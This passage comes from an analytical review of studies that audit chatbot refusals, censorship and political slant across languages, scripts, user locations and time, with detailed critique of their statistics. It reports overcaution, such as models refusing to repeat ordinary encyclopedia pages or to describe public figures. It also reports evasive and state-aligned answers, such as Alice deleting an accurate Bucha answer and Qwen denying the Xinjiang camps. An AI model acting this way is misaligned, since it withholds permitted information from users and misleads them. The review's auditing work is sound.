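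This sequence is better evidence about causes than a comparison between companies. DeepSeek built both versions of R1 on V3, so the text from V3's pretraining can't explain why the answers became so much more evasive. Later training or a filter is a more likely cause. The change also affected answers in Chinese far more than those in English, so the gap between a model's languages can widen greatly within months. Pan and Xu found that this gap was small in the models they tested, but that may not hold for later ones.

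The May version also deflected in Chinese on subjects outside China. It answered in detail when the China Media Project asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. Language made less difference on territorial claims. Even in English, both versions of R1 gave a stock answer that Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India administers, has belonged to China since ancient times.

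Gaps can also run opposite to the expected direction. The same organisation asked Alibaba's Qwen in English, Chinese and Danish whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that the English answer followed the Chinese leadership's priorities more closely than the Chinese and Danish answers, which openly discussed how the government tries to steer public opinion. This is only one question, but it is a reason to test for gaps in both directions.

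### The war in Ukraine

Researchers have studied the war in Ukraine in more languages than any other recent conflict. Samokhodskyi tested Yandex's assistant, Alice, and DeepSeek along with the four Western chatbots. Alice refused 86% of the questions in English but none in Russian, and it endorsed Russian propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion.

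With only seven questions, 86% means six answers and 29% means two. Six refusals in English and none in Russian would be unlikely if language made no difference (p = 0.03, exact McNemar's test). The DeepSeek result, two answers in Russian and none in English, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5), although the wording of the two answers is still worth investigating.

The Western chatbots never endorsed propaganda, but in 5–19% of cases they treated an established fact as a matter of opinion. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, quotes Grok's reply that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". Counting refusals and factual errors would miss an answer like this. Whether it is a fault depends on the question, since who provoked a war is more open to interpretation than whether Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha.

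Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice writing an accurate English answer about the Bucha massacre and then replacing it with a refusal. In the opinion article *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi argues that Alice is designed to stay silent for foreigners and spread disinformation to Russians. The recording is good evidence that something blocks answers after Alice has begun writing them. The pattern across languages is weaker evidence that the differences are deliberate, and the project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says that the project's goal is not to prove intent.

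An opposite result has led to a similar accusation. Respublica, a Lithuanian news site, reports that YandexGPT, Yandex's language model, refused 27% of questions in Russian and far fewer in foreign languages. The site concludes that the purpose is to isolate Russians from information. If critics see both more and fewer refusals in Russian as signs of state control, the direction of the gap can't prove it.

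The two tests used different questions, so they don't show that Yandex changed its approach, but Yandex had a reason to. In May 2024, Russian officials complained that Russian chatbots were too reluctant to discuss the war. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Yandex's model "a terrible coward", according to Respublica. Another official, Valery Fadeyev, said ChatGPT at least had answers and asked why Russian tools hesitated (The Moscow Times, 2024). Government pressure can therefore reduce refusals as well as increase them.

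A model's national origin is a poor predictor of its answers. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had trained further, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian. For ten disputes, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, they asked each model how likely the factual position was to be right compared with the Russian government's. When given a detailed analytical prompt in Russian, Saiga, the model for Russian speakers, gave the factual position an average of 78%, while Lapa, one of the models for Ukrainian speakers, gave it 50.5% and favoured the Russian government's position on six of the ten disputes.

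Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text may have included more writing that rebuts Russian propaganda, while Lapa's may have included little political text in Russian. They did not examine the training text, so this is a guess. The format of the question also affected the answers. In Russian, Gemma gave 35% to the view that Ukrainians are a distinct nation when it had to list and rank the arguments, but 75% when the question was conversational. The 35% figure conflicted with the rest of that answer, in which Gemma had written that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger.

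*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested newer commercial models in many more languages. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages, ten times each. The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average for the pro-Ukrainian ones. It can range from −100 to 100, and negative numbers favour Ukraine. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, even Russian, but by very different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.

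Chupilkin then matched languages to the countries where they are official. Countries whose languages had balances less favourable to Ukraine tended to view Russia more warmly (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid (−0.71 across 41 donors). One possible explanation is that wartime propaganda in each language has entered the training text, but Chupilkin didn't trace any of it there.

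Part of the pattern may come from how poorly the models understand some languages. When a model understands a language poorly, its ratings may drift towards the middle of the scale, which would bring the balance closer to zero and make its answers look friendlier to Russia. The balance closest to zero, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with very little text online. Poor understanding is a much less likely explanation for Russian and Mandarin. Having the models rate uncontroversial true and false statements in all 112 languages would show how much of the difference comes from comprehension.

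Language doesn't always matter this much, even for questions about the same war. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 prompts about the war to four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources in responses*, 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The sources were roughly similar across the five languages. None of these is the main language of either side, which may be why the researchers found so little difference.

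### Beyond Russia and China

Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel found another gap between the languages of opposing sides when they asked ChatGPT how many civilians had died in the Middle East conflict. It gave significantly higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew, according to idw, a German science news service. They also compared answers in Turkish and Kurdish. Death tolls make a good test because researchers can compare numbers without a judge model to interpret tone, though the correct figure may be in dispute.

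*How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, an overview of three studies, reports traces of Chinese government controls in Chinese models' answers in Japanese, Russian, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Hindi, including in other companies' products built on these models. It also describes an Estonian report that found DeepSeek's answers about Estonia became more evasive and ideological as the questions turned to more recent times.

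The available studies of India and Pakistan measure social bias and political leaning rather than political refusals. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) scored social bias in the answers of six open models. The average was 1.46 in Bengali, 1.41 in Hindi, 1.40 in English and 1.30 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The paper concludes that safety training protects English better than Indian languages, but the averages only partly support this, because English was in the middle of the range. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) placed older models on a left–right scale. They tended to lean liberal, especially in English, but this is weak evidence of whether they would discuss the Pakistani army or a banned party more freely in English than in Urdu.

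Few audits ask about Iranian, Turkish or Gulf politics in the local languages. The Oversight Board compared requests about five countries that criminalise criticism of the authorities with requests about five that don't, and found that widely used models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression (*An Export We Don’t Want*). This comparison varied the country being asked about rather than the language of the request.

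## Large audits across languages, locations and time

An audit of one country's politics can show that a model is more guarded in Russian than in English, but not whether it is just as guarded in Arabic or Zulu, whether people in other countries get the same answers, or whether the difference will still exist next month. Larger audits have tested for these things, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. The rates they found are out of date, but an audit of the same size would run into the same problems today.

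### Political figures in six languages

Noels and colleagues started with descriptions of famous people that language models had written for an earlier study. The descriptions cover 3,991 people who have Wikipedia articles in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, the six official languages of the United Nations. The researchers kept the 2,371 who were politicians, diplomats, activists, political scientists or military personnel. The prompt was "Tell me about", followed by the person's name.

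The 14 models came from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. Google's Gemini counts as two of them, one with its adjustable safety filters off and one with the default filters. Some models don't support all six languages, so the study collected 156,486 answers, exactly 66 per person out of a possible 84. Each model therefore seems to have described each person once in each language it supports. One answer per person in each language is enough to estimate how often a model refuses in Arabic, but not to tell whether its refusal to describe a particular minister happened by chance.

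To find refusals, the researchers gave a judge model each answer along with a summary of the person's Wikipedia page. The judge decided whether the two broadly described the same person, whether they described different people, or whether the answer was a refusal. It classed 3.3% of the answers as refusals and 8.8% as descriptions that didn't match the person. The researchers then divided the refusals into three types:

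- *Error refusals*, in which the service returns a moderation error instead of an answer. Only DeepSeek and Gemini did this.
- *Canned refusals*, in which exactly the same text appears in reply to many different questions. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave these, as did Baidu's Wenxiaoyan on rare occasions.
- *Generated refusals*, which cover everything else. Every model produced some, and YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral produced the most.

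For several models, one language stood out:

| Model | Main language of the developer's country | Language with the highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Russian | Russian |
| YandexGPT | Russian | Russian, with a high rate in Spanish too |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | Chinese | Arabic |
| Mistral | French | Arabic |
| Claude and GPT-4o | English | Chinese |

The paper's abstract describes censorship as predominantly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. When refusals are compared by language, only the two Russian models fit that description. More models fit it when refusals are compared by the country of the person being described. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often to describe people born in China, and the Russian models refused most often to describe people born in Russia. With its default filters on, Gemini refused most often to describe people from the United States and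 other developed countries. These results show that the subject affects refusals, but they don't show that the language does, because a model could avoid its own country's politicians equally in all six languages.

### Refusals that only show ignorance

Some of the refusals had little to do with politics. When the prompt misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, Mistral replied that it could draw only on its training data. When the prompt named Michael Collins, Gemini pointed out that two famous people had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The judge counted both replies as refusals, although Gemini's was arguably a reasonable response to an ambiguous name.

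Noels and colleagues acknowledge that a model may decline because it lacks information about the person. They add that it could have invented a biography instead, so declining might still reflect extra caution about certain figures. That is possible, but developers also want a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks information, and how often it does will vary with language for reasons unrelated to politics. Its training data may include many Spanish texts about a Peruvian minister and none in Arabic, where the name is also written in a different script. This could be why a French model and two Chinese ones all refused most often in Arabic.

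Invented answers also make refusals harder to compare across languages. Suppose a model can't identify a politician in either French or Arabic. If it makes up an answer in French but replies in Arabic that it has no information, the audit records a refusal only in Arabic, even though the French reader is worse off.

The 1,620 people in the original collection whom the researchers left out had other occupations and could serve as a control set. If Mistral also declined to describe them more often in Arabic, by a similar amount, ignorance or general caution would be a better explanation than politics.

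### Why the omission rates are hard to compare

The researchers also looked for omissions. A judge model checked each description against the UN's 17 development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of 14 international crimes, including genocide and corruption. For each item, it decided whether the description portrayed the person as helping, harming, both or neither. The researchers counted a missing accusation as an omission if at least 80% of the models accused the person of some crime. In English, for instance, 310 figures from the "other developed countries" group met this threshold, and GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of them.

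Noels and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for answer length, so their omission rates partly measure brevity. Short answers have less room for accusations or praise, and the models that tended to omit the most, Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT, also wrote the shortest answers. DeepSeek's answers were nearly three times as long as Claude's on average.

High omission rates need not follow political lines either. In Spanish, Meta's Llama 3.2 left out widely recognised harms to the development goals for 20% to 55% of the people concerned, depending on where they were born. The rate for Meta's larger Llama 3.1 never exceeded 10%. Company policy is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two models from the same company.

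The rates also can't be compared between languages. English is the only language that all the models support, so a different panel of models sets the 80% standard in each of the other languages. A fact might count as essential in English but not in Spanish only because the panels differ. Using the same list of facts about each person in every language would solve this.

### Varying language, location and subject together

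Lipphardt and colleagues varied the query language, the user's location and the subject country separately in their audit. They collected 1,118 provocative statements and questions, most of them tied to one of 12 countries. About half were political, such as a complaint that China had deteriorated under a certain vice premier. The rest concerned religion, sexuality, hate speech or generally unsafe subjects such as building a bomb. The researchers wrote everything in English and machine-translated it into 12 other languages. Twelve native-speaking colleagues reviewed the translations and made mostly minor edits.

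The team ran seven models on its own computers, reached seven others through their APIs and tested DeepSeek V3 both ways. From the statements about each combination of country and subject, it picked ten by hand and up to ten more at random. It sent these in every language and, for the online models, from every country where the service was available. For example, a model might receive a statement about Cuba, written in Zulu, from a server in Turkey. The audit produced over 700,000 answers and cost about 5,100 euros.

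German had the highest rate of hard moderation (complete refusals), and Zulu had the highest rate of soft moderation, the study's much broader category. Portuguese had the lowest total.

| Query language | Hard moderation | Soft moderation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |

According to an appendix to the paper, German has the lowest hard-moderation rate, which contradicts the main text. The main text is probably right, because its two German rates add up to the German total.

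The researchers suggest that models have learned Germany's strict content rules, and that they respond cautiously in Zulu because they have seen little Zulu text. Tokenizers, which split text into fragments, may also turn harmless Zulu words into pieces that resemble forbidden ones. The researchers tested none of these explanations. Poor comprehension could also produce the Zulu result, because an irrelevant answer counts as soft moderation even if the model misunderstood the question.

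In *HealMed* (2026), a later study of medical questions, GPT-4o openly refused 2% of questions in Zulu and none in English or German. The newer GPT-5.4 refused in only about two of its 3,600 answers across nine languages (0.06%). The rates for individual languages show that these refusals were in Portuguese and Japanese, not Zulu. Open refusals in Zulu may therefore be less of a problem in newer models, at least for medicine. The study doesn't show whether evasive answers in Zulu have also become rarer.

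The German and Zulu rates also combine all five kinds of statement, and models moderated only 17% of the political ones, against 53% of the hate speech and 70% of the generally unsafe ones. German's high refusal rate could therefore come largely from sexual or hateful content. The audit had no neutral control set, but its non-political statements could play a similar role. The researchers have published the models' answers, so anyone could compare the gap between German and English on political statements with the gap on the others.

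### What the classifier counted as moderation

The measured rate of soft moderation depends on the classifier. Lipphardt and colleagues used two judge models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and a classifier they trained themselves. Gemini flagged 15.7% of the answers as soft-moderated, GPT flagged 16.7%, and the custom classifier flagged 53.9%.

The researchers think the judge models miss real cases, such as the answer mentioned earlier in which Gemini strongly disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people. Their custom classifier flagged it, but neither judge did. The researchers agree with the classifier because the user wanted support for a prejudice and the model wouldn't give it. Under this definition, a model must support a hateful statement to avoid being flagged.

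This result may be an artifact of how the researchers trained the classifier. They wrote or selected 102 harmless prompts, such as a remark about sunny weather, and 102 provocative ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each prompt 100 times. They appear to have used the answers to provocative prompts as examples of soft moderation and the answers to harmless ones as examples of normal replies, then added material from two existing safety datasets. A classifier could do well on such examples partly by recognising sensitive subjects. Its 98.7% accuracy was measured on a held-out portion of the same data, so it doesn't rule this out.

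The results for WizardLM, an older model without safety training, show that the custom classifier responds to more than the subject. WizardLM received the same kinds of statements as the other models and often agreed with them, and the custom classifier flagged only 13.2% of its answers. GPT flagged 42.1% of them, apparently because it treated the agreement itself as a fault. Two people reviewed more than 12,000 classifications and judged the custom classifier right in 91% of cases. This is evidence that the classifier follows the researchers' definition, but not that the definition measures withheld information well.

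The definition of soft moderation matters especially for political slant because it covers both answers that correct a dangerous claim and answers that repeat a government's denial. When someone told Gemini that anorexia was great, it disagreed and explained that anorexia is a serious illness. When someone asked Qwen 3 about the persecution of Uyghurs, it replied that China had never set up re-education camps in Xinjiang. Since both answers count as soft moderation, a higher combined rate in some language could mean either better or worse information.

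The headline rates combine all three classifiers, so they are much closer to the two judge models' rates than to the custom classifier's. If the majority label is used, as it is for hard moderation, the custom classifier determines the result whenever the two judge models disagree. The paper gives no error rates by language for any of the three, so some of the ten-point difference between German and Zulu could come from classifier errors.

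The researchers also report that moderated answers were shorter, with a median of 398 characters compared with 906, and arrived in about half the time. They suggest that an early filter may be stopping these answers. But shorter answers take less time to generate, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a filter.

### Whether the user's location matters

Queries from Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8% across all locations. The difference between Russia and each other country was statistically significant except for Cuba and Iran. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest regulation, culture or infrastructure as possible reasons. However, the services available in these countries were very different:

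| Location of the server | Online models that answered |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, United States | All eight |
| Russia | DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 |
| China | DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Cuba and Iran | DeepSeek V3 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest overall moderation rate, at 38.4%, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest, at 20.6%. None of the three GPT models was available from Russia, so Russia's average would be high even if every model answered users in Russia the same way as users elsewhere.

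A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole difference. DeepSeek's online version moderated about 30.3% of its answers. If Grok's rate was also about 30%, which is close to the overall average, then the mean of the three models is

(38.4 + 30.3 + 30.3) / 3 = 33.0

This equals Russia's rate without any effect of location. The calculation assumes that each model contributed the same number of answers. The paper describes comparing locations in pairs and correcting for the number of comparisons, but no adjustment for which models were available. A fairer test would compare Russia with Germany using only the three models that answered in both. DeepSeek was available in all 12 locations, so its answers could be used to compare them all.

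Other results compare the same model across locations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when queried from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. However, the statements sent from India and Brazil may have partly differed, because the team drew up to half of each group of statements at random, and apparently not always the same ones.

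The evidence is also weaker than 260 independent answers per location would provide. Each location has about 260 answers because 20 statements were asked in 13 languages, but answers to translations of the same statement are not independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 7. The 21-point difference between India and Brazil is then about 1.9 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large roughly 6% of the time, whereas the paper reports a p-value below 0.0001. A paired comparison of the ten statements used in both countries would be more reliable.

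The choice of VPN adds some uncertainty. The team checked the VPN servers against a location database, but it used one VPN company for China, another for Cuba and Iran, and a third everywhere else. In eight of 14 countries, the choice of VPN significantly changed where web traffic ended up, according to *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026).

The paper's abstract overstates the evidence on location. It reports that moderation rates differ by up to 60% in relative terms between locations, but its example compares German and Zulu, which are languages. The clearest effect of location was geoblocking, which made seven of the eight online services unavailable in Cuba and Iran.

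The paper is also inconsistent about DeepSeek. According to the abstract and conclusion, the model moderates more when people run it on their own computers. But in the results section, the soft-moderation rate is 26.8% for the online version and 23.2% for the local one, while the hard-moderation rates are 3.5% and 4.0%, respectively. The detailed figures are more credible, partly because the online version also moderated far more statements about religion in China (41.4%, compared with about 24% for the local version).

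Differences between developers were much larger than most of the location effects. The online version of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, moderated 47.2% of the statements about China, compared with 20.4% for the other online models. These rates combine all the query languages, so they don't show whether DeepSeek moderates more when the query is in Chinese.

### Repeating the question or widening the audit

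Lipphardt and colleagues generally sent each statement once for each combination of model, language and location. They would have preferred five attempts with a majority vote, but couldn't afford it.

The Oversight Board tested ten models in March 2026, repeating every prompt five times but using only English and one location, Australia. The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, and 14% of the same requests about more permissive countries. Because language and location stayed the same, they can't explain this difference, but the test also can't show whether a Thai speaker in Bangkok would get the same refusals.

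The Board's treatment of failed requests is worth copying. Of 14,000 planned requests, 476 produced no usable response because of technical problems. The Board left them out of the refusal rate, then checked whether they were concentrated in particular parts of the data and found no significant pattern. In an audit of many locations, counting failed requests as refusals could inflate the refusal rate for countries with unstable connections.

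### Following refusals over time

Large audits usually cover a few weeks or months. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test about every two weeks. Of its 421 topics, 401 come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 come from research on subjects that China censors.

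For each topic, the researchers chose up to ten English Wikipedia pages, for a total of 3,121 different pages. They used the phrase "repeat after me" to ask each model to repeat the text of a page. They tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in English, and DeepSeek V3 in both English and Chinese, using machine translations of the same pages for the Chinese tests.

Most chatbot audits have no original text to compare the answers with. When a model is asked to repeat an encyclopedia article, the correct answer is the article itself, so anything missing or altered is easy to spot. But people rarely ask chatbots to do this, and a model may refuse to repeat an article about Tiananmen but answer a question about it, or the reverse.

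In September 2025, the average refusal rate was 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's rate was almost the same in both languages tested, at 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Its rates were far higher on the 20 topics that China censors, but still nearly equal across languages, at 31.4% in English and 30.5% in Chinese.

The near-zero gap covers only open refusals, so it doesn't mean that readers of the two languages got the same text. When DeepSeek didn't refuse, it was more likely to repeat the page word for word in English and to summarise it in Chinese. When Dai and colleagues asked it to repeat a text about Taiwan, it wrote instead that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. They didn't count such substitutions as refusals. The overall gap also hides differences among the 20 topics. DeepSeek refused most often on freedom of speech and liberalism in English, and on the persecution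 of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule in Chinese.

Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the length of the text, so many of them may not be political. The researchers doubt that length was the real reason, though, because the model repeated more than 380 pages that were longer than a page on the persecution of Uyghurs that it had refused to repeat. From mid-August, they tried again with a shortened text after a refusal, and counted the refusal only if the model refused again.

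### Two sudden changes in 2025

The system detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza. GPT-5's rate did not rise. GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September, as Texas legislators debated and passed a bill on abortion medication. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30% shortly afterwards.

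Each topic has only about ten pages, so GPT-5's rise to 20% comes from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the rise for Israel comes from about four. Some of the 421 topics will jump by chance, especially since GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused the same 173 pages. The earliest GPT-4.1 run was also incomplete.

To follow up on the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent several prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. A single attempt can therefore miss a refusal that most users would get.

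The follow-up shows that refusals were common in September, but the researchers had no similar set of 100 attempts from August for comparison. There is some indirect evidence of a rise. If GPT-4.1 had always refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75% of the time, the chance of seeing no refusals in three earlier tests would have been less than 2%. This evidence is weaker if the researchers picked the page from several that had not been refused in those tests. Their conclusion that GPT's refusals on abortion probably increased is reasonable, but the connection with Texas is only a guess.

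*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), co-written by one of the same researchers, reports that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their usual level a week later. OpenAI could have introduced a restriction and quickly withdrawn it, or two borderline pages could have produced the pattern by chance. Repeating those pages 20 times in every round would help distinguish these explanations.

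Incomplete runs can also create false changes. DeepSeek's refusal rate barely moved in either language across the complete runs, but its English rate rose from 2.5% on 14 August to 4.7% in an incomplete run on 29 August. That run covered only 1,480 of the usual 3,774 items (some pages count under more than one topic), and the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69. The items that ran probably included a larger share of the sensitive ones.

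### What a single audit misses

A one-time audit can't distinguish a lasting language gap from a temporary one. Someone who tested GPT-5 on abortion only in the first week of September 2025 might have reported unusual caution, while someone who tested it in August would not have.

Metaxa and Engler stress that nobody can find out what a chatbot would have said last year unless someone asked it at the time. They add that many chatbots now remember personal details and past conversations, which makes them harder to audit. A test account with no history may get different answers than someone who has been writing to the same chatbot in Persian for a year.

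More frequent tests make it easier to match a change to an event. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. If tests run every two weeks and each round takes about ten days, they can't show whether a model changed before or after a particular vote in Texas.

Monitoring also needs a stable way of recognising refusals. When Dai and colleagues moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, they needed an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases. GPT-5 also tended to offer a summary or remove the sensitive parts instead of refusing, and the refusal rate did not count many of these responses. Part of the fall in the refusal rate from 3.9% to 1.2% may therefore reflect a different way of withholding the text. This could also happen in only one language. The gap in refusal rates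 between languages would then close even though users of that language still received less information.

The main obstacle is money. One round of AI Watchman cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150–210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds would cost $11,180–14,300 a year, and the researchers estimate that enough repetition to measure chance variation could multiply this by a hundred. Much of the expense comes from making models read and copy whole encyclopedia pages. A monitor of language gaps could put 100 short questions, half of them controls, to a model in ten languages, five times each. This would take 5,000 requests per round, not many more than AI Watchman now sends to each model, and each request would contain far less text.

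## Experiments that change only the script or the country named

In a large audit, questions about different countries usually also differ in wording, and questions in different languages differ in almost all of the text given to the model. A controlled experiment changes one feature of a request and keeps the rest the same. Researchers have done this with the script of a Chinese question and with the country named in a request.

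### One language in two scripts

Mainland China uses Simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. The grammar and most of the words are the same, so researchers can change a question's script with little change to its wording. "Tell me about Taiwan" is 告诉我关于台湾的事 in Simplified characters and 告訴我關於台灣的事 in Traditional. A model can tell the two versions apart because computers store the characters that differ as different codes.

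Ahmed and colleagues used the two scripts to test seven American models between November 2024 and January 2025, all since replaced. They left out Chinese models because they wanted to study what models absorb from censored text, not restrictions that developers add on purpose. Each prompt asked the model to "tell me about" one of 1,638 subjects:

- 582 keywords from lists of terms that trigger censorship on the Chinese internet. The researchers sorted these into anti-government, pro-government, sexual and other terms.
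- 500 people, chosen at random from a US government commission's database of political prisoners in China.
- 65 subjects that the researchers picked themselves, covering politics, religion and the United States.
- 491 random nouns, checked to make sure they had no political meaning, as the control set.

They asked about each subject ten times in each script. For each model, that makes 11,470 answers per script on the sensitive subjects and 4,910 on the nouns.

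The wording is nearly constant. The researchers converted the subjects with Google Translate, and some words differ between the regions. For example, 土豆 means "potato" on the mainland and usually "peanut" in Taiwan. These differences are tiny compared with those between Chinese and English.

### More refusals in Traditional characters

Overall, the models refused less often in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones, the opposite of what should happen if text from the censored Chinese internet made them more reluctant to answer. The table gives the number of refusals when the researchers asked in Chinese, and when they asked in English but told the model to answer in one of the Chinese scripts.

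| Model | Asked in Simplified | Asked in Traditional | Asked in English, answer in Simplified | Asked in English, answer in Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2,665 | 4,392 | 1,305 | 1,423 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,019 | 2,182 | 875 | 947 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,078 | 1,511 | 700 | 570 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 905 | 677 | 314 | 423 |
| GPT-4o | 726 | 524 | 712 | 674 |
| GPT-4o mini | 220 | 282 | 169 | 290 |
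| Llama 3.2 | 237 | 267 | 161 | 178 |
| All seven models | 7,850 | 9,835 | 4,236 | 4,505 |

Most of the difference between 9,835 and 7,850 comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Without it, the totals are 5,443 and 5,185. The researchers say GPT-4o was the only model that refused more in Simplified characters when asked in Chinese, but their figures show that Gemini 1.5 Pro did too.

Politics is unlikely to explain the extra refusals in Traditional characters. When asked in Chinese, the models refused more often in Traditional than in Simplified for every category of subject, and they refused sexual terms most often. The companies' safety training may work differently in the two scripts. In some of the refusals, the model may also have lacked information, because the researchers looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which a model might also use when it has no information about one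 of the 500 prisoners.

Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of "censorship bias". Under this rule, Claude 3.5 Haiku's higher refusal rate in Traditional characters counts as evidence, although it is hard to see how censored mainland text would cause it. Six models had a significant difference when asked in Chinese, and four of them refused more in Traditional. The results show that the script affects how often models refuse, but they don't suggest that censorship is the cause.

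### What the answers contained

The content of the answers fits the censorship explanation better. In Simplified characters, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs' festivals and crafts, then mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. In Traditional characters, it described mass detention and accused the Chinese government of genocide. Its answers about Tiananmen Square mentioned the 1989 student protests in both scripts, but only the Traditional one said that troops had put them down and caused many casualties. A count of refusals would miss these omissions, but the researchers chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

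To measure such differences across all the answers, the researchers used three kinds of software.

A sentiment analysis program scored how positive, negative or neutral each answer was. Four of the seven models gave significantly more opinionated answers in Traditional characters than in Simplified. On pro-government subjects, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive in Simplified characters.

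*Resemblance to censored text.* The researchers trained a classifier on two online encyclopedias, Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, and Baidu Baike, which has to follow Chinese censorship rules. When tested on news articles, it labelled 93% of those from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of The New York Times as uncensored. When the questions were in Chinese, GPT-4o, Llama and both Gemini models gave significantly more censored-looking answers in Simplified characters.

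The Claude models showed the reverse pattern, in which a substantial share of Traditional answers looked censored but almost no Simplified ones did. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction, so the results table lists "no evidence" for Claude instead of a gap in the other direction.

*Word associations.* The last program measured how closely the models associated opinionated adjectives with each subject. When asked in Chinese, GPT-4o and both Claude models showed stronger associations in Traditional characters, but the Claude models also did so for the random nouns.

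### Differences that also appear for ordinary nouns

The random nouns show how far answers in the two scripts differ for reasons other than politics. There were seven models and four measures, including refusals, which makes 28 tests for each kind of question. Counting the published p-values below 0.05 gives these totals:

| Language of the question | Significant differences on sensitive subjects | Significant differences on random nouns |
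|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| English, with an answer in Chinese | 15 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

If the script made no difference, each set of 28 tests should produce one or two significant results by chance. The tests on nouns produced far more. Ahmed and colleagues argue that they found much more evidence of bias on the sensitive subjects than on the nouns. This is true for the questions in Chinese but barely true for those in English, even though the smaller number of nouns made differences harder to detect. They also did not test whether the gap on sensitive subjects was larger than the gap on nouns.

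Many of the p-values are probably too small because the researchers appear to have treated ten answers to the same question as independent. For refusals by Gemini 1.5 Flash, the published p-value is about 10⁻¹³⁴, which is what a standard calculation gives if all 11,470 answers in each script are treated as independent. That gap is large enough to remain significant after almost any correction, but GPT-4o mini's gap of 282 refusals against 220 might not. If the correlation between repeated answers were 0.8, the p-value for GPT-4o mini would rise from 0.003 to about 0.3, although comparing the scripts subject by subject would recover some precision.

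The nouns are also an incomplete control. They can reveal a general difference in style between the scripts, but not a difference in political opinion unrelated to censorship. Most people who write in Traditional characters live in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Even if nobody had ever censored the Chinese internet, people in Taipei would probably describe Taiwan's status differently from people in Beijing, and a model could learn both descriptions without this affecting its answers about potatoes.

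The researchers acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script could explain some of their results. Their experiment is good evidence that changing only the script can change a political answer, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason.

### Asking in English for an answer in Chinese

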